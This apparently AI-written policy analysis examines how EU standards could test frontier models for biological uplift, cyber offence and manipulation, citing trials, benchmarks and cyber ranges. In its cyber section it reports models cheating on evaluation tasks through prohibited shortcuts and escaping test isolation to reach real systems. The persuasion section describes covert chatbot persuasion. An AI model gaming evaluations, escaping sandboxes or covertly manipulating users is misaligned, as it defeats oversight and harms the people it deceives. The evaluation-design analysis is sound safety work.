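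Four of the 77 people with models completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without. The ratio of the success rate with models to the rate without was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with models cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubling it.

The AI models did seem to help people get further. The group with access to them was ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps and succeeded in growing cells about six days sooner. After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers chose a statistical model that pooled all the tasks, which gave an estimated 1.42-fold improvement on a typical task.

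| Trial | Participants | What it measured | With a model | Without | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Accuracy on computer-based problems | – | – | 4.16 (2.63–6.87) |
| Anthropic, Mythos Preview | 33 experts | Marks for a written plan | 0.64 | 0.37 | 1.7 |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | 10 novices | Laboratory procedure, first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 3.0 |
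| Hong and colleagues, main result | 153 novices | Three core laboratory tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |
| Hong and colleagues, pooled | 153 novices | A typical laboratory task | – | – | 1.42 (0.74–2.62) |

### Why high scores did not carry over to the laboratory

Both of the larger trials used 2025 models that outperformed most virologists on written tests, yet the lower end of the computer-based trial's interval almost equals the upper end of the laboratory trial's. The trials measured different outcomes, so their ratios are only roughly comparable, but the difference is too large to ignore.

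One explanation is tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people normally pick up by working beside someone experienced. Participants in both groups of the Active Site trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which suggests they needed to see how things were done. But more than half of the group without models managed to grow cells, a task experts had expected to depend heavily on personal teaching. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that inexperience is weak protection in any case, because the simplest path to misuse requires only foundational skills.

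Another explanation is that novices did not use the models well. Four in ten never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have been the quickest way to get help. But novices who used the models more were no more successful at growing cells, so more use alone would probably not have closed the gap.

The models also gave wrong advice. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the participants' conversations and notebooks, focusing on a step that needed no manual skill, choosing the right materials and method. The original analysis had credited 56 people in the model group with requesting the right materials, of whom only 12 completed the task. But many of the 56 had ordered several materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used a combination and method that could have worked, so the success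 rate at the bench may have been as high as 41%, about double the rate implied by the original count. The other 27 might still have failed with the right materials, but poor advice clearly explains part of the result.

In this reanalysis, Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions. The Active Site result is therefore weak evidence that a current model would give a novice little help. The control group's result should stay useful for longer, because it shows how far novices get with the internet alone. Experts disagreed widely about that baseline before the trial. A standard could use it to plan new trials, even though the models tested in this one are out of date.

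### How many people a trial needs

Hong and colleagues expected about 19% of the control group and 40% of the model group to complete the core tasks, in which case about 75 people per group would have been enough to detect the difference. The actual rates were so low that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

A standard formula shows how quickly the required number grows. Suppose testers want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power) and accept a 5% risk of announcing one that does not exist. If p₁ is the success rate without the model and p₂ the rate with it, then

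people per group ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The factor 7.85 follows from the chosen power and error rate. To detect a rise from 10% to 20%, a trial needs 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.16) ÷ 0.01, or about 200 people per group. For a rise from 5% to 10%, it needs about 430. Both are doublings, but the second is harder to distinguish from chance because the absolute difference is smaller. The Active Site control group achieved 6.6%, and detecting a doubling of that rate would take about 320 people per group, four times as many as took part.

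The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million. If costs rose in proportion to the number of participants, a trial with two groups of 430 would cost nearly $11 million. The true figure would probably be lower, since METR reports that most costs are fixed and that testing another model on participants already recruited is straightforward. Time and staff are harder to find than money. Four people worked on the trial for over a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. Developers usually have a few days to a few weeks between the end of training and release.

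A standard that required a laboratory trial before every release would therefore delay each model by months or encourage trials too small to detect uplift. Small trials are the greater danger if the standard lets a model pass when the trial finds "no significant uplift", because a provider could improve its chances of passing by recruiting fewer people. Almost any model would pass a trial with five people per group.

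A better rule would require the provider to show that the upper end of the confidence interval for uplift is below a set limit. In the Active Site trial the interval ends at 2.62 times the baseline rate, so the models would have met a limit of three times that rate but not a limit of twice. A small trial produces a wide interval and fails under this rule, so providers have a reason to recruit enough people. The drafters would still have to justify the limit.

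Trials can also get more information from each participant. Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that uplift studies should not rely on significance tests at all, because people and circumstances vary too much. They recommend dividing a procedure into segments that everyone attempts, and recording how the model helps or misleads people in each. The Active Site trial supports this approach, because its records of individual steps showed a benefit that the final success rates did not. Such records would be valuable in guidance, but they do not give an authority a clear threshold for failing a model.

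METR proposes scheduling trials separately from model releases. Independent teams would test several models at a time, perhaps twice a year. Between trials, developers would use question sets, which the trial results would help to validate. Developers could pay for the trials jointly, or government institutes could run them. A European standard could build on such a programme without making every provider run its own. However, this approach relies on providers being able to tighten safeguards after release if a trial turns out badly. A provider that has published a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) for anyone to download cannot take them back, so open models would need stronger evidence before release.

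### Where developers set the threshold

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education to produce and use known weapons with catastrophic potential. It reaches the second, CB-2, if it can replace the rare specialists whom a well-resourced team would need to develop a new weapon with similar potential. The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework made a similar distinction between helping novices with known threats and helping experts with new ones.

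The two companies therefore agree fairly well on which situations should worry them, but they have no common measure of when a model has created one. Anthropic does not quantify "significantly" in its definition. It uses the numerical marks in its tests, such as 0.80 on the long tasks or the virologists' average on the question set, only to identify results that deserve attention. For Mythos 5.1, the company wrote that it was hard to say with full confidence whether the model passed CB-1, and applied the safeguards anyway.

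Anthropic has followed this precautionary approach since 2025, when it introduced stricter protections with Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific education make weapons. A standard could similarly require safeguards unless the provider shows that uplift is below a limit, which would require less of the tests than proving that a model is dangerous. However, some harmless models would also be restricted, and the restrictions would affect biologists with legitimate questions.

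CB-2 is harder to standardise because deciding whether a model has reached it depends mainly on expert opinion. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. For Mythos 5.1, experts rated the model's help from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or simple search) to 4 (insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert). The median among the biologists was 2, and nobody gave a 4. Anthropic concluded that the model lacked original ideas and strategic judgement, but still restricted access to some of its biological abilities.

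Mowshowitz agrees with the company's decision on the next model, Mythos 5.2, but complains that nobody outside the company knows what higher number would have changed it. This is a serious defect for a standard, because two providers could get the same ratings and make opposite decisions, and the Commission would have no basis for saying which was wrong.

### Chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons

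There is much less evidence outside biology. All the automated tests in Anthropic's September card concern biology. For chemical weapons, which the thresholds also cover, the company relied on three chemistry experts. Two considered the model's help comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, while the third gave it 0. With so few reviewers, replacing one could change the conclusion. Neither threshold covers radiological or nuclear weapons.

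Biology warrants particular attention because a model might lower one of the main barriers to a biological weapon, which is skill. Romero-Severson and colleagues point out that states can restrict nuclear weapons by controlling fissile material, whereas biological agents occur in nature and people can multiply them with common equipment. A model that explained nuclear physics perfectly would still not supply the fissile material. The same reasoning applies in part to radiological weapons, which also require a controlled material, but less well to chemical weapons, many of whose ingredients have ordinary industrial uses.

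These differences may justify less testing for nuclear risk, but they do not make a biology test valid for the other three. If a harmonised standard listed all CBRN risks in its scope but contained only biological tests, a provider could gain a presumption of conformity for nuclear and chemical risks that it had hardly examined. The drafters could avoid this by setting test methods for biology alone and requiring only a documented assessment for the rest.

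### What a public standard could print

Anyone can obtain a published standard, including people who want to build weapons. A realistic test of dangerous knowledge would have to contain dangerous knowledge, so the Virology Capabilities Test avoids openly hazardous material, and developers describe their long tasks only in general terms. Secrecy also keeps the answers out of training data and away from people who might look them up. Zhang and colleagues stopped using one of their question sets early after participants found its questions online.

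A standard could still state which topics a test must cover, what qualifications its writers need, how experts should produce the human baseline, how many attempts a model gets and how testers score them, all without printing any questions. A trusted body could hold the questions, as examination boards do. The AI Office, which has ordered CBRN evaluations from a contractor, might be able to help with this.

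Keeping a biology test secret would reduce outside scrutiny. Researchers found the faulty tasks in the international cyber exercise by reading transcripts of what the models had done. Far fewer people could look for such errors in a secret test, and a provider that failed might be unable to check whether the question or the model was at fault. If each provider instead used its own secret questions, their scores would not be comparable.

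### Do these tests measure the risk of an attack?

No test described here estimates how likely an attack is. Even the Active Site trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and its participants did not have to combine the tasks into one project. They also had no harmful intent and no reason to hide their work. In terms of the risk formula above, the trial measured only the chance of success at a few steps.

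Novices may also be the wrong people to study. Someone with laboratory experience can ask better questions, recognise bad advice and carry out good advice, so a model might make an expert dangerous long before it did the same for a beginner. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases that are consistent with this concern. Anthropic disclosed them in September 2026, and in each, scientists had used Claude for biological research that raised concerns about misuse. METR accepts that trials with expert teams are necessary, but expects them to be much harder to run because experts are hard to recruit, success at original research is hard to define, and the work needs closer supervision.

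A provider can measure how much its own model adds to the risk, and it is responsible for that part. A standard should not ask it to measure how many people want to commit an attack, because it cannot. Uplift results can also inform estimates of the overall risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters associated a future finding of fivefold uplift with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Their estimates of biological risk also moved closer together after they saw the Active Site results and one another's forecasts.

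That relationship is a judgement and may be wrong, but it ties a trial result to a stated change in risk. It also suggests that the threshold should be defined by uplift, and that question sets and agent tasks should be used to decide which models need a trial.

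## Cyber offence: tests with clear answers that age quickly

The results of cyber offence tests are usually easier to check than those of biology tests. For example, a program can check almost instantly whether the model obtained a protected file. A tester can therefore run a hacking task hundreds of times and score every run automatically, whereas a laboratory trial takes months and needs trained staff.

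The field also has a common vocabulary in the CWE list of weaknesses and the ATT&CK catalogue of attack techniques, so two testers can check whether their tests cover the same ground. Testers can also build an isolated copy of a company network, let a model attack it and delete it afterwards, which is much closer to a real attack than a biology test can safely get. The isolation sometimes fails. Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from four developers reached real systems during security evaluations in the summer of 2026.

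### What the tests score

The four main kinds of test differ in how much of an attack they cover.

| Kind of test | What counts as success | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Question sets | The answer matches a key | NL2Bash, which asks for computer commands that carry out a plain-language instruction |
| Security puzzles | The model finds a hidden string, called a flag | Cybench (40 puzzles), InterCode |
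| Known software flaws | The model makes a vulnerable program crash, or gains control of it | CyberGym (1,507 flaws), ExploitGym (898), ExploitBench (41) |
| Simulated networks | The model completes some or all steps of an attack across several machines | The Last Ones, Cooling Tower, Zero Energy |

As in biology, question sets are easy to run but measure only knowledge. Puzzles require the model to act, but each usually tests one skill. Other tests use known vulnerabilities from real software. ExploitBench gives partial credit across 16 levels, so it can distinguish between models even if none fully succeeds.

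Cyber ranges are simulated networks in which a model must carry out dozens of steps in the right order. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) began with public puzzles and then built its own ranges. Ghanem (2025) explained in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that the puzzles were too simple and unrealistic, and that they represented defenders' monitoring poorly.

Automatic scoring checks a model's answer but not how the model reached it. AISI tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and all of them sometimes used workarounds or prohibited actions to get the flag. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that they did so in between 7.8% of runs (Claude Mythos Preview) and 14.1% (GPT-5.4). A real attacker would use any route that works, so some shortcuts are evidence of skill. Others exploit a fault that exists only in the test. Telling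 them apart requires examining records of what the model did, so the tests take more work to score than they first appear to.

### From beginner puzzles to a hardened network

In 2024 the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. No model solved an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at such tasks.

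Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. It finished in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later finished in two of ten. Ten attempts are too few to rank the two models, because three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%.

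Mythos Preview at first failed Cooling Tower, a range for industrial control systems, but it got stuck in the part that simulates ordinary office computing, so the failure did not show whether it could attack industrial systems. This problem of construct validity matters for the Code of Practice, which includes attacks on critical infrastructure in its definition of cyber offence. More specialised tests are appearing, and the U.S. Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) describes one for power systems.

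By May, AISI had tested a newer version of Mythos Preview that completed both ranges. In the summer, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 nearly completed The Last Ones, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*.

AISI also tracks a time horizon for cyber tasks, similar to METR's but at 80% reliability. It estimated the doubling time at eight months in November 2025 and 4.7 months in February 2026, which raises the implied growth from nearly threefold a year to nearly sixfold. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then outperformed even the faster trend and began to exceed what the tests could measure.

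AISI had warned in April that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to show differences between the strongest models. It therefore spent five months building a new range, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps. Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy contains no weak path for the model to find, and its network follows many of the practices that security experts recommend.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved the Zero Energy cyber range in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, noted that AISI's chief executive had expected the range to last much longer.

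Zero Energy separated two generations of models perfectly, but its success rate cannot separate the two models that solved it. Those two still differ in time and cost. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. A test would stay useful for longer if the standard recorded the cost of each success as well as the success rate.

### Which tests still separate the leading models

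In 2025, Vanschoren gave CyberSecEval as the example of a mature set of cyber tests. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) compared leading models on about fifteen cyber benchmarks, which did not include CyberSecEval. This does not prove that CyberSecEval's tests are saturated, because some of them measure propensities and weaknesses, such as susceptibility to prompt injection, and a more capable model does not automatically score better on those. But several of the benchmarks that were used to compare the models' ability to attack were already saturated.

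| Test | Results | Could it still separate leading models? |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Mythos Preview close to the maximum | No |
| CyberGym | Leading models close to the maximum | Probably not |
| SCONE-Bench (flaws in 405 smart contracts) | Mythos Preview exploited all of them | No |
| ExploitBench and ExploitGym | Large gaps between models in June 2026 | Yes, in June |
| CyScenarioBench (complete attack scenarios) | Mythos 5 36.7%, Mythos Preview 29.2%, Opus 4.8 16.6% | Yes, in June |
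| The Last Ones | GPT-5.6 Sol and Mythos 5 nearly complete it | Barely |
| Zero Energy | Two models at 100%, one at 0% | Only by time and cost |

The highest achievable score on a test can also be well below 100%. In CyberGym, about 5% of the tasks describe the flaw too vaguely for a model to know which one to use. ExploitGym estimates that only 60% to 70% of its flaws allow the kind of control that counts as success. On that estimate, no model could reach a threshold of 75%, however dangerous it was. Drafters of a standard would have to know a test's highest achievable score before setting a threshold.

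The field therefore has mature vocabulary and techniques, but individual tests do not stay useful for long. Vanschoren expected this and recommended that policy explicitly allow better methods to replace existing evaluations.

### Exploiting flaws and finding them

An attacker has to find a weakness in software and then work out how to exploit it. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it described a leap in both skills and gave access only to selected organisations so they could secure their software. Epoch AI examined the public evidence for each skill separately.

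The evidence on exploitation was strong. Epoch AI combined the benchmarks, most of which measure exploitation, into an index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

Some observers had nevertheless concluded that the two models were equally good, partly because the tests they relied on were nearly saturated and some published scores came from an early version of Mythos Preview, which was much weaker than the version Anthropic's partners received. A standard would therefore have to require a provider to test the version it plans to release, or to repeat the tests if the model improves afterwards.

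The evidence on finding flaws was much less clear, because models already scored near the maximum on every public benchmark for this skill. Epoch AI instead counted the serious vulnerabilities that 21 large organisations disclosed. The number was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May.

That result may reflect a large budget as well as a much better model. Anthropic had promised its partners up to $100 million in free use, and an older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. The start-up AISLE reported that even small open models could recognise several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic had showcased. On curl, a heavily checked code library that had already been through several AI scanners, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model was probably comparable to an elite researcher, but that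 earlier models were already very good. Mythos Preview's practical advantage may be that it raises fewer false alarms and is better at identifying which flaws are serious.

The Code of Practice names both skills, but a standard based on the tests available in mid-2026 would have covered exploit development well and vulnerability discovery poorly. To fill the gap, testers would need software with unpublished flaws, and they would need to give every model the same budget so that the results didn't simply reflect how much money was spent on the search.

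### One attempt or twenty

Even on the same tasks, two laboratories can report very different scores for the same model if they count attempts differently. If a model has a probability p of succeeding in each attempt, and the attempts are independent, then

probability of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If p is 5%, the model fails 20 attempts in a row with a probability of 0.95^20, or about 36%, so it succeeds at least once in about 64% of sets of 20. Two laboratories could therefore truthfully report 5% and 64% for the same model. Real practice varies almost as much. The table applies the formula to the numbers of attempts that Epoch AI found in use.

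| Attempts allowed per task | Where testers use this rule | Reported score if each attempt succeeds 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AISI's puzzles and most public benchmarks | 5% |
| 8 | Anthropic's SCONE-Bench | 34% |
| 12 | OpenAI's puzzles | 46% |
| 16 | OpenAI's simulated networks | 56% |
| 20 | The example above | 64% |

An authority cannot convert a score for one number of attempts into a score for another unless it has the results for each task. On a set of 20 tasks, a model that always solves one and never solves the others scores 5% whether it gets one attempt at each task or 20. A model that has a 5% chance of solving each task on every attempt also scores 5% with one attempt, but 64% with 20. Providers would therefore have to report how often the model succeeded on each task.

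The number of attempts a test should allow depends on the attacker's situation. If the target detects a failed attempt, the attack may end there, so the single-attempt success rate matters most. A criminal who attacks thousands of companies can fail many times and still succeed. GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy had a median cost of $168. At that price per attempt, a model with a 5% success rate would cost about $3,400 per success. Many criminal groups could pay that, so a low single-attempt score does not necessarily mean the risk is low.

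Fixing the number of attempts does not guarantee that laboratories will agree either. Suppose two laboratories each give the 5% model ten attempts at a task, and a single success crosses the threshold. Each laboratory has a 40% chance of seeing a success, so they would disagree almost half the time. With 59 attempts each, they would disagree only about 9% of the time. Drafters could avoid much of this problem by basing the threshold on an estimated success rate with a margin of error instead of a single success.

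A model's score also depends on the software used with it. The consultancy Booz Allen ranked models by how well they attacked a test network, using the network's logs as proof. Claude Mythos scored 80, and the next best model scored 49. But inexpensive software that organises a model's work during an attack erased the ranking, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*. Two laboratories could therefore disagree about which model was more dangerous if only one of them used such software.

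Laboratories also need to use the same computing budget, measured in tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes). AISI allowed 2.5 million tokens for its easier puzzles, 50 million for the harder ones and 100 million for The Last Ones, where Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73 million tokens, so with a limit of 50 million, at least half of its successes would have counted as failures.

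This seems to contradict the international joint exercise, in which doubling the budget produced almost no additional successes. The likely explanation is that the exercise tested weaker models, which got stuck early and could not use the extra computing. Research by AISI and the security company Irregular found that recent models need large budgets to perform at their best. Testing with a budget that was ample for one year's models may therefore understate the abilities of the next year's.

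A test budget set in money would stay useful for longer than one set in tokens. A standard could require testers to spend at least as much per attempt as a specified kind of attacker could afford. As computing became cheaper, the same sum would buy a more demanding test, just as it would buy the attacker a more capable assistant.

### How the scores compare with real attacks

Until autumn 2026, test scores rose much faster than attacks. Software makers were fixing record numbers of vulnerabilities, but by 3 November experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation, according to Martin (2026), *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*.

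Three weeks later, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The two accounts may concern different things, since attacks can increase without exploiting newly discovered flaws. Victims also need time to notice an attack, report it and establish whether the attacker used AI. Either way, a provider that waited for evidence from real attacks before adding safeguards would probably add them too late.

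The attackers combined cheap open models, or illegally resold access to commercial ones, with software written for authorised security testing. This made their attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. But the NCSC, the UK's cyber agency, wrote that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel", and the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, 2026). A week later, the agency responded to the Zero Energy results in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (NCSC, 2026).

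Both assessments can be right, because one describes what criminals were doing and the other describes what the best models could do with their safeguards off. In the risk formula, the attacks of autumn 2026 mainly reflect more attempts. The hardest tests would not have predicted this rise, because they measure the chance of success against a difficult target. A record of cost per success might have helped predict it.

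Attackers' use of open models also matters for a standard. In July 2026, AISI found that recent open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. A provider that restricts a closed model therefore delays the spread of its cyber abilities by only some months, unless the same rules apply to open models.

Omissions can make the tests too easy or too hard. Zero Energy had automatic protection on its computers but no security team to respond to alarms. AISI also turned off a Windows protection that did not work properly in the simulation, and used software without the latest updates. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reported that a mistake in a router's set-up let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones. Nobody knows whether the models would have succeeded without that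 mistake.

On the other hand, Zero Energy had none of the forgotten accounts, old equipment or employees who make mistakes that real companies have. It also had no cloud services, which most companies use. Its results are good evidence that the models can overcome strong technical defences without help, but weak evidence of how often they would succeed against an average European hospital or bank.

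Test designers also choose the attacker's target. A criminal who cannot break into one company can try another, so a model that fails on a hardened network may still do great damage elsewhere. A spy who wants one particular laboratory's research cannot switch targets but may have more patience and money. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC expects AI to make hostile actors faster and more efficient without fundamentally changing their goals. A set of tests that included both weak and strong targets would cover more of these attackers than the hardest available cyber range alone.

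AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. This omission matters less than it would in biology, because a model can carry out a cyber-attack itself. AISI gave the models only access to the Zero Energy network and an objective, which a beginner could have supplied. A model that succeeds alone every time would therefore raise a beginner's chance of success from near zero to near certainty. But a model that fails alone may still save an expert weeks of work, and a test without people cannot detect this. Such help is also easier to measure in cyber than in biology, because researchers could give groups with and without a model identical copies of a network and compare how far they got.

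Test results for models used in defence may also fail to carry over to practice. The British government's *When AI leaves the lab* points out that testing in synthetic environments gives only "a limited understanding of real-world use". Defenders have to work with real systems that they may not be free to break, a constraint attackers don't have. The gap between test scores and practical results could therefore be smaller for attackers than for defenders.

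### Could a standard prescribe the method?

The case for a method requirement is that the main sources of disagreement are known and testers can control them. A standard could require a provider to

- test the version it intends to release, with safeguards off to measure capability, and test the safeguards separately
- include puzzles, software flaws and simulated networks, with both weak and strong defences
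- run a minimum number of attempts and report the success rate, time and cost for each task
- use tools at least as good as those available to attackers, and a budget that such attackers could afford
- examine the records of successful and failed runs for shortcuts and faults in the test

None of these rules refers to a particular benchmark, so they could still apply if every test in the table above were replaced. They would also stop a provider from lowering its score simply by allowing fewer attempts or a smaller budget.

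Supporters of a process requirement can reply that the methods have changed as quickly as the tests. Since 2023, AISI has moved from questioning models in a chat to setting them puzzles, then to simulated networks and then to hardened ones, and it plans to add active defenders. Drafters working in 2024 might reasonably have prescribed puzzles and a budget of 2.5 million tokens, and a provider following those rules today could miss most of what its model can do. European standards take six years on average, so any rule about tools or budgets might be obsolete before it took effect. A process standard would require each provider to use current methods and explain why it chose them.

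But "current methods" is also a vague requirement, and a provider that wants a low score has an incentive to interpret it in its own favour. The Commission would then have to argue about the number of attempts, the tools and the budget in each case, which a standard should prevent. The rules listed above are specific enough to settle many of those arguments, and most of the rules refer to what attackers can use and afford rather than to the technology of a particular year.

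Saturation is also less dangerous than it seems. If every leading model passes an old hacking test, providers treat them all as capable and add safeguards. It is more serious if a capable model looks harmless because the tester used too few attempts, poor tools or a small budget. A standard therefore needs strict rules on elicitation more urgently than the newest tasks.

Old tests could remain useful for models behind the frontier. If a model cannot finish The Last Ones with many attempts and a large budget, its provider has a reasonable argument that it could not carry out a harder attack alone. AISI published a template for such arguments in November 2024. As more models exceed the AI Act's computing threshold, some providers could use such a test to avoid the most expensive evaluations, as long as they also considered how the model might help a skilled person.

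The evidence does not yet support a numerical threshold for harm. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cyber capability at launch, and AISI considers its results consistent with that rating. But no study links success on Zero Energy to a number of real attacks or an amount of damage. Until one does, a high score can justify requiring stronger safeguards as a precaution, but the score that triggers the requirement will remain a policy choice.

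## Harmful manipulation: persuasion can be measured, but harm is hard to define

Good tests of manipulation need human participants, because a program can't confirm that a model has changed someone's mind the way it can confirm that a model has stolen a protected file. Researchers have recruited thousands of participants, far more than in any of the biology trials, and their experiments measure a model's persuasiveness well. But the Code of Practice covers harmful manipulation, which also depends on how the model persuades people and what happens as a result.

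### Persuasion, manipulation and harm

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) treats manipulation as one kind of persuasion. Rational persuasion gives people relevant facts and sound reasons, and it works only if these survive scrutiny. Manipulation bypasses people's ability to reason, for example by exploiting their fears or misrepresenting the facts. The researchers call this "process harm", and it occurs even if the attempt fails. What they call "outcome harm" occurs only if people change their beliefs or behaviour in a way that damages their own interests.

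Testing how persuasive a model is reveals little about how manipulative it is, and vice versa, because a model can be either without being the other. For example, a model that uses accurate facts to persuade a smoker to quit is not manipulative, while one that tries to frighten people into a bad investment is manipulative even if nobody invests.

| Property | Usual way to measure it | Is there an accepted method? |
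|---|---|---|
| How persuasive the model is | Randomised experiments with people | Yes |
| Whether it uses deceptive or exploitative means | Counting manipulative cues or false claims in its replies | Partly: the techniques exist, but there is no agreed list of what to count |
| Whether large-scale harm results | No direct test | No |

EU law puts most weight on harm. Besides its rules on general-purpose models, the AI Act bans certain manipulative practices, but only if they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. Before a model is released, however, testers can observe only what it does and how a limited number of people respond.

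### How a persuasion experiment works

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, used a design that is now common:

1. Participants rate their agreement with a policy statement from 0 to 100.
2. A computer randomly assigns each of them to a persuader or to a control group.
3. The persuader argues for the statement in a text conversation. The control group chats with an AI model about a neutral topic.
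4. Everyone rates the statement again.
5. The researchers compare the two groups' final ratings, taking the first ratings into account.

If the average final rating is 60 in the persuasion group and 46 in the control group, the effect is 14 points. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the groups differed at the start. The control group also shows how much ratings change simply because people answer the same question twice.

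The median conversation in this study lasted 14 minutes. The researchers preregistered their experiments, committing to a plan before seeing the results. A standard could prescribe both conversation length and preregistration without much difficulty.

### AI against debaters and canvassers

Hackenburg and colleagues, several of them from the UK AI Security Institute, ran four experiments with 6,923 participants and nearly 19,000 conversations. The human persuaders were 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, spent an average of eight paid hours preparing, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

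| Human persuaders | Effect on opinion (points) | AI's advantage (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI moved opinion by about 13 or 14 points, depending on the study. Coaching let debaters who had lost to the AI practise against it and see what it would have written in their place, but this did not significantly improve their results.

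AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it provides. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited AI to roughly human length and speed, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and AI did no better than the coached debaters. A provider could therefore make its model look much less persuasive by shortening its replies during the test, so a standard would need rules on elicitation here too.

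Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell when a persuader had made things up. Detecting deception therefore requires checking the claims rather than asking participants whether they felt deceived.

A fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants talked to an AI model or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for years, and could then donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to the AI increased the average donation by 21 pence, and talking to a canvasser increased it by 7 pence. This makes it harder to argue that participants merely tell researchers what they want to hear.

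When the researchers contacted participants from the first three experiments again five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation study, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision. The harm a persuasive model could do therefore depends partly on how often people talk to it, which a study of a single conversation cannot measure.

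### What happens in ordinary use

Participants in these experiments are paid to discuss a topic the researchers chose. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people choose their own topics. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters in three US states, who first used it for four weeks to become familiar with it.

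For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against the user's view on universal basic income (a regular state payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. Everyone else used the unmodified chatbot. At the end, some of these users had a single conversation about the same policy that was openly meant to persuade them.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. The researchers also calculated the share of people who would change sides on a payment of $1,500 a month, which was 1 percentage point for covert persuasion and 21 for the open conversation. The 95% confidence interval for covert persuasion runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the campaign may have had no effect on that question.

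The effect was small partly because the subject rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of the treated group's conversations. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen a mention, so Velez and colleagues added economic news and topic suggestions to everyone's home screen. Even then, 40% of the group never saw a mention.

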